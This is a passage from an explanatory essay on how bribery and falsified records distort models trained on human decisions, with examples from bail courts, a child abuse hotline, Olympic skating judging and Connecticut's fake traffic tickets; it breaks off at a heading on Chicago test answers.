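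The protection ends when the recorded features predict who pays. With the same rates as Alder Construction's applications, a group's release rate would rise from 30 to 65 percent if half its defendants paid, overtaking an honest group at 60 percent. In the case of the lawyer whose clients all bought release and mostly fled, the predicted judge would release those clients first. Averaging removes a judge's inconsistency but keeps any misconduct that follows a pattern in the recorded features. The predicted judge's success in New York is therefore weak evidence for imitating a corrupt court, where payments are likely to come repeatedly from the same lawyers or firms.

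### Mistakes, aims and payments

A model that predicts missed court dates better than judges do may still be worse at what the judges are trying to do. They might want to avoid separating a parent from small children, or fear one violent crime more than ten missed hearings. Economists use the term omitted payoff bias for the error that results when a researcher scores decisions on one outcome but the decision-maker was weighing others. Kleinberg and colleagues checked two possible aims, and found that re-ranking defendants by risk need not worsen racial disparities and that using a model trained only on missed court dates also reduced violent crime.

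A bribe is also an omitted payoff, but one the researcher would be right to leave out, and the same is true of less dramatic private interests. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* describes how adding bail recommendations to judges' risk reports in Kentucky changed their decisions even though the predictions stayed the same. Albright found that recommendations of lenient bail increased its use by 50 percent. The explanation offered is that a recommendation gives judges "cover", because a mistake does a judge less harm if it agrees with the recommendation. Nobody bribed these judges, but their rulings responded to personal consequences that should not count under the legal standard.

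Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test that distinguishes a judge's systematic prediction mistakes from unusual preferences about which cases deserve bail. The University of Chicago Crime Lab (2024) applied the test to New York, defining a systematic prediction mistake as misestimating the risk of groups of defendants, given their recorded characteristics. The researchers don't need to know a judge's preferences, because they check whether any preferences, within certain limits, could explain the judge's choices.

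A judge who dislikes both missed court dates and needless jailing will release defendants below some level of risk and jail those above it. This cut-off can be high or low, and it can differ for young and old defendants if the judge cares about age, but it must be the same for defendants who are alike in every respect the judge cares about. Among such defendants, average risk must be below the cut-off in every released subgroup and above it in every jailed subgroup, so no cut-off can explain the decisions if any released subgroup is riskier on average than a jailed one.

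Nobody can observe whether jailed defendants would have missed court, so the test uses other judges' decisions to put bounds on their risk. Suppose a strict judge sees 100 young defendants who have never missed court before and releases 50, of whom 5 fail to appear. A lenient judge with comparable cases releases 90, of whom 15 fail to appear. If all 100 were released, at least 15 would miss court and at most 25 would, because the lenient judge jailed only 10. The strict judge's released defendants account for 5 of these, so between 10 and 20 of the 50 people that judge jailed would have missed court, a risk of at most 40 percent.

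Now suppose the strict judge also releases some young defendants who have missed court several times before, and 45 percent of them do so again. The cut-off would have to be at least 45 percent to explain these releases and at most 40 percent to explain the jailings. The judge fails the test. (These numbers ignore sampling error, which the actual test takes into account.)

Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes of this kind. Having an algorithm instead of these judges decide the cases where the mistakes occur would improve on the current system.

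The result depends on an exclusion assumption, which is that some recorded feature affects a judge's view of the risk but doesn't otherwise matter to the judge. In the example, that feature is the record of past attendance. A judge who wanted to give people with bad records another chance would fail the test even if they judged everyone's risk correctly. The test also assumes that judges have no private reasons for wanting a particular person released, though they may have private information about risk.

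A judge may also release defendants because their lawyer pays for it. If the file names the lawyer, the test's result depends on how the researcher treats that feature. If the researcher lets judges' preferences depend on the lawyer, the corrupt judge can have a separate cut-off for the paying lawyer's clients and pass the test. If the researcher assumes that lawyers matter only as evidence of risk, the same releases look like prediction mistakes. The test doesn't identify the bribe in either case. Choices alone can't distinguish an improper aim from an unusual one. This is a small instance of a general impossibility result about inferring values from behaviour.

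Treating a bribe as a mistake may do little harm if the only goal is to set bail, because the proposed algorithm, which predicts missed court dates, would also prevent releases bought with bribes. But treating bribes as mistakes would be a poor way to find corrupt judges.

### How bribery breaks the assumptions

#### Comparable caseloads

Every method that compares judges depends on the judges hearing similar cases. In a corrupt courthouse, a defendant can pay to appear before a lenient judge. Suppose 50 people in the contraction example intend to flee and pay a clerk to put them on the lenient judge's list. They look safe on paper, so both the judge and the model release them, and 40 of them disappear. Only about 6 of the 50 ordinary defendants they replaced would have missed court. The model's failures rise from 95 to 129, a failure rate of 12.9 percent, and it now looks worse than the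 stricter judge even though the model hasn't changed.

Kleinberg and colleagues checked that recorded features did not vary with a judge's leniency. That check would miss these 50 people, whose files look ordinary. The comparison would have been impossible in Luzerne because the juvenile court had a single judge.

#### Judges who rank cases alike

Comparing lenient and strict judges is simplest if the strict one jails everyone the lenient one would jail, plus some more, a condition economists call monotonicity. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design*, a 2026 paper, gives an example of how it can fail. Judges deciding who is liable for negligence each hear 1,000 cases, 600 involving negligent people and 400 involving careful ones. The most accurate judge finds 95 percent of the negligent and 5 percent of the careful liable, or 59 percent overall. The least accurate finds 55 percent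 of the negligent and 45 percent of the careful liable, or 51 percent overall. Monotonicity fails because the first judge finds more people liable overall but far fewer of the careful ones.

Comparing such judges can even give an estimated effect the wrong sign. In the paper's example, being wrongly found liable raises a careful person's chance of later negligence from 10 to 20 percent. If a finding has no effect on people who were already negligent, the accurate judge, who wrongly holds 20 careful people liable, adds 2 future cases of negligence, while the inaccurate judge, who wrongly holds 180 liable, adds 18. A researcher sees that the "stricter" judge made 80 more findings and had 16 fewer later cases, and concludes that being found liable cuts the risk of later negligence by 20 percentage points, even though it lowers nobody's risk.

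A judge who sells releases creates the same pattern whenever the buyers are riskier than the people who stay in jail. His overall release rate can still look normal, particularly if he jails more of the defendants who don't pay. Bribery is therefore another reason to doubt monotonicity, in addition to the one in Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, which notes that monotonicity is particularly unlikely to hold when the comparison relies on randomly assigned decision-makers.

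#### Honestly recorded outcomes

Training on outcomes helps only if nobody has tampered with the outcome records. A missed court date is fairly objective, but a clerk has to record it and can falsely mark it as excused. In the earlier example, 80 of the corrupt lawyer's 100 clients fled. If a bribed clerk erased three quarters of those absences, the model would learn a risk of 20 percent for these clients instead of 80, making them look safer than everyone else, whose true risk is 22 percent.

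Rearrest is a worse outcome to use in this respect, because it brings back the problems of police data, including invented charges.

### Ranges instead of single estimates

When an assumption is doubtful, a researcher can drop it and report a range. This is partial identification: finding every value that the data and the remaining assumptions allow. Rambachan and colleagues set up their framework by limiting how much the jailed and released groups can differ. Write μ₁(x) for the observed failure rate among released people with file x, π₀(x) for the share in jail, and δ(x) for the unknown difference in risk between the jailed and the released. Then

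P(Y = 1 | X = x) = μ₁(x) + π₀(x)δ(x)

A developer who assumes δ is zero gets back the naive estimate. One who assumes it lies between 0 and 30 percentage points gets a range. With no assumption at all, the lowest possible risk comes from supposing that every jailed person would have appeared in court, and the highest from supposing that none would. For the 1,000 defendants with identical files, whose true risk is 28 percent, the ranges are:

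| Who buys release (invented figures) | Naive estimate | Jailed people 0–30 points riskier | No assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | 10–28% | 4–64% |
| People like the rest of the 600 | 16% | 16–31% | 8–58% |
| People who plan to flee | 24% | 24–39% | 12–62% |
| Settled people with money | 9% | 9–24% | 4.5–54.5% |

The 30-point limit is correct for the honest court, where the jailed and released differ by exactly 30 points. It fails in the last row, where the safest of the 600 have bought their way out. The people left in jail are then 38 points riskier than those released, so the range based on that limit misses the true value. The range in the last column always contains the true value, whoever pays, but it is too wide to be of much use to a judge.

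Random assignment can narrow the range without any guess about δ. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows that the most lenient decision-maker provides the best lower limit when decision-makers differ only in how readily they say yes. In the strict judge's example, the lenient judge's 15 known failures set the lower limit for all 100 young defendants. This limit is valid only if the two judges hear comparable cases.

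Rambachan and colleagues applied their framework to personal loans at a large Australian bank, where nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The study concerned ordinary lending decisions and did not involve misconduct. When they ignored unrecorded differences between funded and unfunded applicants, a standard credit score looked more accurate for people with higher incomes. They then calculated how large those differences would have to be for the gap in accuracy to disappear, which they call the breakdown level. Readers can judge whether differences that large are plausible. The same calculation would also work for a court suspected of corruption, since an investigator may have some idea how many releases were bought without knowing which ones.

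Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask what can be learned without assuming anything about how the past decisions were made. They study the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy for two groups of people and its fairness, measured by whether both groups receive a given decision at the same rate. The missing outcomes leave the exact trade-off unknown, but Liu and coauthors can sometimes show that an existing yes-or-no algorithm can be improved. They then construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

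A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose an algorithm jails everyone with a certain kind of file, but past judges released 90 percent of such people and only 8 percent of those released missed court. If everyone with such a file were released, between 7.2 and 17.2 percent would miss court, depending on what the jailed tenth would have done. Releasing them all therefore causes fewer errors than jailing them all, if releasing someone who would miss court counts the same as jailing someone who would appear. If both groups have the same share of people with such files, releasing them all leaves the difference between the groups' jailing rates unchanged.

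Conclusions of this kind hold even if some releases were bribed, because they don't depend on why the judge released anyone, but they don't hold if outcomes were falsified. Liu and colleagues can also give a single estimate of the whole trade-off, but only by assuming that outcomes are missing at random, which means that among people with the same file, the court's release decision is unrelated to a person's risk. Every row of the table violates that assumption, including the honest one. Their October 2026 draft is theoretical, and software and real applications are still to come.

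### Judges who override an algorithm

Many courts now give judges an algorithm's recommendation and let them override it. The overrides form a second record of human judgment. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) presents a way to measure whether they improve accuracy, even though outcomes are observed for only some defendants. Ninety percent of the judges in the study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant private information and to overreact less to striking events.

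This suggests that a developer should learn from the best judges' overrides and discard the rest. Nothing in the study suggests that any of its judges took money, but the method would not protect against one who did. A judge who sold overrides to people planning to flee would rank among the poor performers, but one who sold them only to the settled buyers in the earlier example, 95 percent of whom returned to court, would appear to have excellent private information, so the developer would prioritize learning from that judge's overrides.

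## A child abuse hotline and a skating panel: when agreement between experts can be trusted

Ranking judges by outcomes can reward a judge who sells overrides, so a developer might compare experts with one another instead. If only one official in an office takes bribes, colleagues handling similar cases will usually decide differently, so a developer could learn only from decisions on which nearly all the experts agree. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposed this for cases whose outcomes nobody sees. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, developed the idea into a fuller method and tried it on calls to a child abuse hotline.

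### What the hotline's outcomes leave out

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, receives about 15,000 calls a year about possible child abuse or neglect. A call worker decides whether to send a social worker to the home after each call. The county can investigate about 40 percent of calls. It gives call workers a model's estimate of how likely an investigation is to end in out-of-home placement, which means the child's removal into foster care.

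The county chose foster care placement as the outcome to predict because it is serious and depends less than other outcomes on one person's quirks. But call workers have to judge whether a child is at risk, and many children at risk never enter foster care because the family gets some other kind of help. The social worker's visit may also reduce the danger by itself, so that a child who badly needed the visit is never placed. A model trained on placement gives calls about these children low scores. If call workers came to rely on it, the agency would mostly investigate families it was likely to separate, and could miss children whom early help would have protected.

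De-Arteaga and colleagues use the term "construct gap" for this mismatch between the recorded outcome and the real aim. The call workers' decisions contain some of the missing information, but also their mistakes. The method is meant to keep the information and leave out the mistakes by using the decisions as labels only where the workers agree.

### Estimating agreement from one opinion per case

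Only one worker handles each call, so nobody can count how often two workers agree about it. De-Arteaga and colleagues first train a model to predict the worker's decision from the file. If the model's probabilities are accurate and it gives a decision at least a 95 percent chance, the workers in the data nearly always made that decision on such calls.

This would be enough if the county assigned calls at random. In practice, different shifts receive different kinds of calls, so a confident prediction might reflect the habits of one person who works nights. To check, the method uses influence functions, a tool from statistics that estimates how a model would change if part of its training data counted slightly more. Here, that part is all the calls one worker handled. Worker h's influence on the predicted probability P for a new call is

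I(h) = −(1/nₕ) ∇P · H⁻¹ · Σ ∇Lᵢ

where nₕ is the number of calls the worker handled. The sum adds up how strongly each of those calls pulls on the model's parameters, with Lᵢ standing for the model's error on call i. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total error over all the training calls, converts the pull into a change in the parameters, and ∇P converts that change into a change in the prediction.

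The next step is to rank the workers by the size of their influence, with s₁ the largest, and calculate Σ j·sⱼ / Σ sⱼ. This equals 5.5 for ten equally influential workers and 1 if one worker has all the influence. For the hotline, a call counted as agreed if this figure was above 4 and more than 80 percent of the total influence pushed towards the predicted decision, or if no worker had more than a negligible influence on the prediction.

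The training label is the workers' decision for agreed calls and the recorded outcome for the rest. The developer trains one model on the merged labels. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that merging doesn't increase the labels' expected error, provided that on agreed calls the workers' decision matches the true risk at least as often as the recorded outcome does.

### How well the merged labels worked

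A simulation tested the method on cases where the right answers were known. It used real vital signs from emergency-room patients and 20 invented experts' decisions about whom to treat first. The scores below are the chance that a model ranks a random patient who needs priority above a random patient who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Simulated experts | Outcomes only | Expert decisions only | Merged labels |
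|---|---|---|---|
| Guess on one group of patients, accurate on the rest | 0.796 | 0.544 | 0.858 |
| Usually wrong on that group, accurate on the rest | 0.796 | 0.432 | 0.860 |
| Half the experts turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| One expert sees 95% of the women and turns them all away | 0.795 | 0.615 | 0.801 |
| All the experts turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

These experts make random errors, systematic errors or biased decisions, but none acts for private gain. The scenario in the fourth row comes closest to a lone corrupt official, since one person controls nearly all the cases of one kind. The influence check protects the model in that scenario. When De-Arteaga and colleagues loosened the check so that only a tenth of the influence had to push towards the predicted decision, the score fell from about 0.80 to 0.596.

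They then used 46,544 real calls from 2010 to 2014, before the county introduced its model. To see whether the merged labels captured more kinds of risk, they looked at two facts kept out of the training data: whether the social worker found the allegation substantiated, and whether the family was offered services. Substantiated allegations and offers of services were both considerably more common among the calls the merged-label model scored highest than among those the placement model scored highest. The two models were about equally good at predicting placement, and a model trained only on the workers' decisions was much worse at it.

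This is encouraging, although substantiation is also an opinion, and the social worker who gives it may share the call worker's mistaken beliefs. The 2018 version had made little difference on the same hotline's data. It used the workers' decisions only for calls they consistently declined to investigate, and there were few such calls.

### Agreement and correctness

The method assumes that experts who agree are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues point this out and add that decision records can't confirm it. If 97 percent of similar files get the same answer, the experts may all know something, or they may share a prejudice or a source of income. Outcomes don't always settle the question either. Doctors who believe that a certain kind of patient cannot recover may withdraw treatment, and the resulting deaths will seem to confirm their belief.

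The 95 percent threshold does exclude a good deal of misconduct. Alder Construction, the invented firm that paid bribes on half its weak permit applications, won approval for 65 percent of them. That is far below the threshold, so the method would ignore the officials' decisions on those applications. Bribery would affect what the method learns only if nearly all officials made the same bribed decision for the same kind of applicant.

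The influence check also fails in a court like Luzerne's. If one judge decided every case, giving his cases more weight would give all cases more weight, leaving the trained model essentially unchanged. His measured influence would then be close to zero, which the method would treat as agreement among experts even though the decisions reflect one man's habits.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest a demographic check to help developers decide whether to trust the experts. It measures how much merging the labels changes the gap between two groups' selection rates. In the simulation where every expert turned away all women, the women's rate fell by 59 percentage points relative to the men's. Where the method worked, it fell by 10 to 21 points.

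Among the quarter of hotline calls with the highest scores, 48.8 percent involved at least one Black child under the placement model and 50 percent under the merged model, so merging seemed to make little difference to racial disparities. A larger change would have been a reason to investigate but not proof of bias, because groups can differ in their actual needs and the original label may have been the biased one.

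The check is much less useful against bribery, because the developer must choose the groups in advance and the files rarely record who paid.

### Scoring the raters

When several people rate the same cases, a developer can estimate each person's reliability directly. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979 to combine doctors' conflicting assessments of the same patients. It starts by taking the majority's answer on each case as provisionally correct. It then measures how often each rater gives each answer when the provisional answer is yes and when it is no. Next it recalculates the answers, giving more weight to raters who now look more reliable, and repeats the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

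Suppose five inspectors each visit the same 1,000 care homes, of which 600 are good and 400 are bad. An honest inspector passes 90 percent of the good homes and 10 percent of the bad ones, and makes mistakes independently of the others. The odds that a home is good are

(600/400) × the product, over the five inspectors, of P(rating | good) / P(rating | bad)

so a pass from an honest inspector multiplies the odds by 9. Now let 200 of the bad homes pay one inspector, who passes all of them and judges every other home honestly. This inspector passes 55 percent of bad homes overall. With enough data, the method finds exactly that figure, and from then on it multiplies the odds by only 1.6 when this inspector passes a home. Only about 10 of the 200 paying homes end up classified as good.

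If the same 200 homes pay three of the inspectors, the majority's answer is wrong for all of them from the start. The honest inspectors fail most of these homes, and the method counts those correct judgments as mistakes.

| Inspectors (invented figures) | Good homes passed: true rate | Good homes passed: estimate | Bad homes passed: true rate | Bad homes passed: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bribed: the four honest ones | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
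| One bribed: the bribed one | 90% | 90% | 55% | 55% |
| Three bribed: the two honest ones | 90% | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Three bribed: the three bribed ones | 90% | 92% | 55% | 8% |

The method now rates the honest inspectors as the unreliable ones and classifies all 200 paying homes as good. More homes wouldn't help, because the method produces these figures even with unlimited data. The bribed inspectors also judge the other 800 homes honestly, which makes them look careful.

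The calculation assumes an honest majority, meaning that most raters are right most of the time. Without this assumption, we couldn't rule out a version of the model that swaps "good" and "bad" throughout and reverses every rater's reliability, because it would fit the ratings equally well. The assumption has to hold for the homes that pay, so a majority that is honest only about other homes isn't enough.

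The method also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently, and the collusion detectably violates this assumption. According to the final estimates, there should be about 59 homes that all three bribed inspectors pass and both honest ones fail, but there are about 167. An analyst who checked for this would learn that the inspectors formed two blocs, but not which bloc took the money. The ratings could look much the same if a competitor had paid two inspectors to fail 200 good homes.

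Newer methods that compare individuals with a group have the same weakness. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, estimate how peer reviewers usually turn their marks for a paper's contribution, soundness and presentation into an overall score, and can then flag reviews that depart from this practice. They estimate that nearly 16 percent of decisions on papers at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, would change without these departures. The method could catch a reviewer who gave a rival's paper high marks on every point but a low overall score, unless most reviewers did the same and made that the norm. It would miss a reviewer who also lowered the individual marks.

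### Traded votes in figure skating

Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity* describes an allegation that five of the nine judges on a figure skating panel at the 2002 Winter Olympics agreed to rank a Russian pair first. In return, the Russian judge would allegedly give high scores to athletes from their own countries in other events. If the allegation is true, a learner that trusted the majority would have treated the bargained ranking as correct.

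The economist Eric Zitzewitz looked for such deals in the scores. In *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (2006), he found that judges in both figure skating and ski jumping gave higher scores to athletes from their own countries. This favouritism need not be deliberate, since a judge may prefer the style of skating taught at home.

The other judges' scores are better evidence of a deal, because an honest judge's opinion of a skater shouldn't depend on whether one of the skater's compatriots is also on the panel. In *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, Zitzewitz (2014) reports that figure skaters with a compatriot on the panel also received higher scores from the rest of the judges, and that this accounted for most of their advantage. They also gained from having a compatriot on the panel of a different event, as they would if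 judges traded votes across events.

Zitzewitz found that when a ski jumping judge scored a compatriot generously, the other judges lowered their scores slightly, just enough to cancel the effect. That result may not be reliable. *Nationalistic bias among international experts* (2022) covered the 2010/11 to 2016/17 seasons and also found that judges favoured compatriots, especially judges from more corrupt countries, but it found no significant change in the other judges' scores.

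Zitzewitz attributes the difference between the sports partly to who picks the judges. Ski jumping's international federation chooses its Olympic judges and tends to pick the least biased, while in skating the national federations choose, and they tended to pick the most biased. Cheng and Gonzalez, in *Difficulty Bias in Figure Skating*, cite a 2008 study by Lee which suggests that skating judges avoid unusual scores because those who deviate from their colleagues lose future assignments. If so, some of the agreement on a panel comes from fear of standing out, and a learner that treats the scores as independent opinions will be too confident.

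### Hiding the judges' names

After 2002 the International Skating Union, the sport's governing body, stopped revealing which judge had given which score. It argued that anonymity would discourage deals, because a judge could promise a vote and then secretly break the promise. But secrecy also protected judges from outside scrutiny. Zitzewitz found that favouritism and vote trading together grew by about 20 percent. Science News notes that this increase was not statistically significant, so the evidence that anonymity failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it made the judging worse.

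Anonymity would also have ruled out the methods described above. Influence functions require a record of which expert made each decision, and Dawid and Skene's method requires tracking each rater across cases. A developer who removes officials' names from a dataset to protect their privacy loses the same checks.

National federations voted to end anonymous judging in 2016. BuzzFeed News' *Top-Level Figure Skating Judges Consistently Favor Skaters From Their Home Countries* used the newly public names to analyse more than 1,600 performances by skaters with a compatriot on the panel. Judges scored skaters from their own country 3.4 points higher on average than the rest of the panel did. For 27 of the more than 200 judges, the odds of such a consistent pattern arising by chance were below 1 in 100,000.

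The ISU's own test flagged scores too far from the average of the other judges on the panel. When BuzzFeed News rebuilt the test, it flagged barely 1 percent of technical scores. The test also applied to one performance at a time, so a judge could add a few points for every compatriot for years without being flagged.

Narrowing the permitted range would catch more judges who act alone, but it could punish honest judges on a corrupt panel. Suppose a skater deserves 100 points and five of the nine judges agree to give 110. Each honest judge is then 6.25 points below the average of the other eight, while each colluder is only 5 points above it. A limit of 6 points would flag all the honest judges and none of the colluders. One judge told BuzzFeed News that on a panel where five or six people have made a deal, someone who refuses to join "can look like they're biased when in fact they are not."

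Skating's scoring rules also discard the highest and lowest marks. In the example, this completely removes the effect of one judge who gives 110, but if five do so the skater still gets an average of 105.7. (The real rule applies to each part of the score separately.)

The ISU sometimes catches individual judges. After the 2018 Olympics it suspended two Chinese judges. One of them, Weiguang Chen, had scored a Chinese skater 25 points above the average in the men's free skate. BuzzFeed News reported that this was the largest boost any figure skating judge gave at those Games. But Dumoulin and Mercier, in *Accuracy and National Bias of Figure Skating Judges*, found favouritism throughout the sport and concluded that the two suspended judges were not the worst offenders.

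Favouritism was still common at the 2026 Olympics. Akabas, in an analysis for the sports-business site Sportico, found that 30 of 36 judges in the short programmes scored their own country's skaters more favourably than the other judges did. Newsday (2026) reported that a French judge in the ice dance final put the French couple nearly eight points ahead of the Americans, who would have won gold without her scores. The ISU said it had full confidence in the result. None of this shows that anyone traded votes in 2026, and a preference this widespread may well be sincere.

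Comparing judges with their colleagues can expose someone like Chen, who departs from the panel alone. When most of the panel shares a practice, whether from patriotism or by arrangement, the comparison hides it and may even make the judges who don't take part look guilty. Zitzewitz learned more because he knew each judge's nationality. This showed him who stood to gain and let him compare panels that included a judge from the skater's country with panels that didn't. Most decision records don't include similar information about the officials who made the decisions.

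## Connecticut's false traffic tickets: finding bad records by checking a second source

A second record of the same event can expose a false record even when nobody knows who gained from the falsehood. In Connecticut, a traffic ticket should appear in two databases. A 1999 state law, the Alvin W. Penn Act, requires police to report the race and ethnicity of the drivers they stop, so that researchers can look for racial profiling. The ticket itself goes to the court system's Centralized Infractions Bureau.

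In 2022 Hearst Connecticut Media revealed that four state troopers had invented hundreds of tickets. The Connecticut Racial Profiling Prohibition Project, the research team that collects the stop data, then compared the two databases. Its audit, published in June 2023, covered more than 800,000 infractions that 1,301 troopers reported from 2014 to 2021, according to CT Mirror.

### Matching the two databases

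The auditors called an infraction overreported if it was only in the profiling database, and underreported if it was only in the court's. This is easy to check when both records carry the same ticket number. But the state police did not add ticket numbers for all infractions until the reforms listed in *Commissioner Higgins Provides Update on Investigation Into Racial Profiling Data* (2024), from DESPP, the department that runs the state police. Without a shared number, an analyst has to compare other details, such as the officer's badge number, the date, the time and the description of the driver.

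The analyst must then decide how closely the records must match. Requiring the times to agree to the minute makes a real stop look false if a clock was slow, but if only the badge and date have to agree, an invented stop can be matched to a genuine ticket the trooper wrote that day. One safeguard is to match each court ticket to only one stop. If a trooper reports five ticketed stops in a day and the court has four tickets, at least one report will then have no match, however loose the other criteria are. The analyst has to remove duplicates first, because a real stop entered twice would otherwise look like one real stop and one invented one.

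The audit's range of estimates reflects these choices. The auditors found no match for 25,966 records. Their upper figure, more than 58,000, also includes records with a possible but tenuous match.

| Unreliable stop records, 2014–2021 | Number |
|---|---|
| No matching court record | 25,966 |
| Tenuous match only | about 32,000 |
| Same stop entered two, three or four times | about 52,000 |
| Total | about 110,000 |

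The rounded figures come from the ACLU of Connecticut's *New Report on False State Police Ticket Records Raises Questions and Concerns* (2024). Ken Barone, who co-wrote the audit, gave a slightly different breakdown in Connecticut Public's *Auditor says latest report 'confirmed our findings'* (2024). He described 38,000 records with more than seven errors each, which are probably the same group as the tenuous matches. The smaller number fits the total of 110,000 that he also gave.

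The unmatched records were 3.2 percent of the total. The auditors also found at least 16,000 underreported infractions from 2015 to 2021, or 2.4 percent, according to the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Commissions Independent Review of Falsified Reporting of Traffic Records* (2023).

The court's records are a good check because they are harder to fake. A trooper could simply type an imaginary stop into the police system, but if an imaginary ticket had reached the court, someone would have been told to pay a fine. State police officials said that no resident had received a fake ticket. But the comparison covers only infractions. Warnings are not reported to the court, so the comparison would not have caught a trooper who invented them.

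### Testing individual troopers

Some mismatches are inevitable in 800,000 records, so the auditors also looked for troopers with more mismatches than chance would explain. For example, if 1 percent of honest reports fail to match, an honest trooper who reports 500 infractions in a year should have about 5 unmatched ones, and the chance of 20 or more is below one in a million.

The threshold matters because there are so many comparisons. With 1,301 troopers and eight years of data, an analyst could run up to 10,408 tests, one for each trooper in each year. A 5 percent threshold would flag about 520 of them even if every trooper had the same rate of honest error.

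The auditors found statistically significant discrepancies for 311 troopers in at least one year, then narrowed the list to the 130 with the most significant inaccuracies. But a significant discrepancy shows only that a trooper's records are unusual. Andrew Matthews, a former trooper who became the police union's executive director, had 224 infractions under his badge number that were missing from the profiling database. He told CT Mirror that his old car had no electronic reporting equipment, so he wrote many tickets by hand and relied on dispatchers to enter the details.

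In the invented example, if 4 percent of the reports from such a car fail to match, we should expect 20 mismatches in 500 reports. A test that assumes the same error rate for every trooper can't distinguish a dishonest trooper from an honest one with bad equipment.

### Why a trooper would invent a stop

The most likely motive was to look busy. In autumn 2018, state police leaders learned that four troopers had falsified records to appear "productive" to their supervisors, according to Connecticut Public's *Investigation finds ‘significant failures’ by CT State Police regarding racial profiling data*. The rewards included better assignments, pay increases, promotions and specialty vehicles. Matthews told News 12 that troopers with low activity missed out on assignments and new cars, and could be transferred further from home. He and the head of the state police said the department no longer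 allowed such pressure.

The four cases count as misconduct here because the troopers falsified records for their own advancement. Two were suspended, one for ten days and the other for two, and the other two retired. The researchers who did the later audit suggested the same motive for the wider set of false records, according to Northeastern University's *Connecticut State Police issued 26,000 fake traffic tickets over eight years*.

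### What a model would learn from the records

A trooper who invents a stop adds a case that never happened, whereas a bribe changes the decision in a real one. A model that forecasts where troopers will make stops would count the invented ones too, a familiar problem in predictive policing. If a model rated troopers by their activity, those who invented stops would get higher ratings.

False tickets would also bias a model trained to predict whether a stop ends in a ticket or a warning. Suppose troopers stop 100 drivers and ticket 40 of them. Ten invented tickets would raise the recorded ticket rate from 40 percent to about 45 percent (50 out of 110), so the model would overestimate how often troopers ticket the drivers they stop.

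The effect on race is more serious, because measuring racial disparities was the purpose of the data. Overreported infractions were more likely to involve white, non-Hispanic drivers, and underreported ones were more likely to involve Black or Hispanic drivers. Both errors make it look as if police stop fewer Black and Hispanic drivers than they do. In an invented example, a trooper makes 1,000 stops on a road where 27 percent of drivers are Black or Hispanic:

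| Records (invented figures) | Stops | Black or Hispanic drivers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1,000 | 300 | 30.0% |
| With 100 invented stops, 10 of them of Black or Hispanic drivers | 1,100 | 310 | 28.2% |
| With 50 real stops also missing, 25 of them of Black or Hispanic drivers | 1,050 | 285 | 27.1% |

The real gap of 3 percentage points almost disappears, so a model built to detect discriminatory stops would not flag this trooper. If errors were as common as in the statewide audit, with the same racial mix, the share would fall only to about 29 percent. But that error rate is an average, and some troopers have more false records.

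Deleting the invented stops solves only part of the problem. In the example, it leaves 950 stops, of which 275, or 28.9 percent, involve Black or Hispanic drivers. The developer would also have to restore the missing stops from the court's files.

### The dispute over intent

Governor Ned Lamont appointed Deirdre Daly, a former federal prosecutor, to find out how widespread the problem was and whether officers had acted deliberately. Her team reported in February 2024 that intentional falsification was "far more limited" than the audit had suggested. Of the 81 active troopers and constables the auditors had identified, 74 had probably not engaged in intentional misconduct. The other seven (six troopers and one constable) may have falsified data on purpose, and Daly's team referred them to internal affairs.

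Daly's report attributed most of the discrepancies to "inattention and carelessness". Dispatchers made mistakes, mobile terminals lost their connections and ticket printers malfunctioned. Supervisors also failed to train troopers in data entry or check their work. The investigators found no evidence that anyone meant to distort the racial data. Union leaders called the audit "rushed" and "sloppy", and said it had done irreparable harm to troopers. Barone replied that the police had months to comment before publication, and that the auditors had never tried to establish intent.

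The two sets of findings are mostly consistent. A stop can lack a ticket because a printer broke or because an officer lied, so Daly could clear 74 officers of probable misconduct without showing that their records were accurate. Barone told Connecticut Public that the investigation had confirmed the audit's findings about the records.

Daly's conclusions about intent are limited because her team relied on the state police's own process for reconciling the records and did not investigate whether officers had deliberately left stops out of the database. The ACLU of Connecticut also objects that the report barely examined retired troopers. One of them had submitted 1,350 tickets that the auditors considered very likely false, and now works for a town police department.

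The ACLU also argues that careless errors should not follow a pattern. Most of the errors came from four of the state's twelve troops, although every troop used the same data system and received the same training, and the errors had a clear racial skew. This is good evidence against purely random mistakes, but it doesn't prove intent. Troops can have different dispatchers, older cars or laxer supervisors. Invented stops might involve mostly white drivers because a trooper making up a driver picks the most common kind, or because the errors came from troops that patrol whiter areas. But a wish to look productive can't easily explain the missing stops of Black and Hispanic drivers, since leaving out a stop makes a trooper look less active. Daly's team did not examine whether those omissions were intentional.

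Later inquiries did little to settle the question. By June 2024, the state police's internal investigators had looked at 16 officers, including seven Daly had referred and nine from their own review. Connecticut's top prosecutor ruled out state charges against the four troopers from 2018 because the time limit had passed, Newsday reported. In August, state officials announced that federal investigators had also closed their criminal case, although seven officers still faced possible discipline (Governing, *Feds Close Investigation into Connecticut’s Fake Traffic Tickets*).

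A developer cleaning these data could remove an unmatched stop without knowing why it was wrong. The reason matters more for records that nobody can check, such as warnings. A trooper's warnings are probably still accurate if a faulty printer caused his mismatches, but if he invented tickets to look busy, he may have invented warnings too.

### Altered test answers in Chicago

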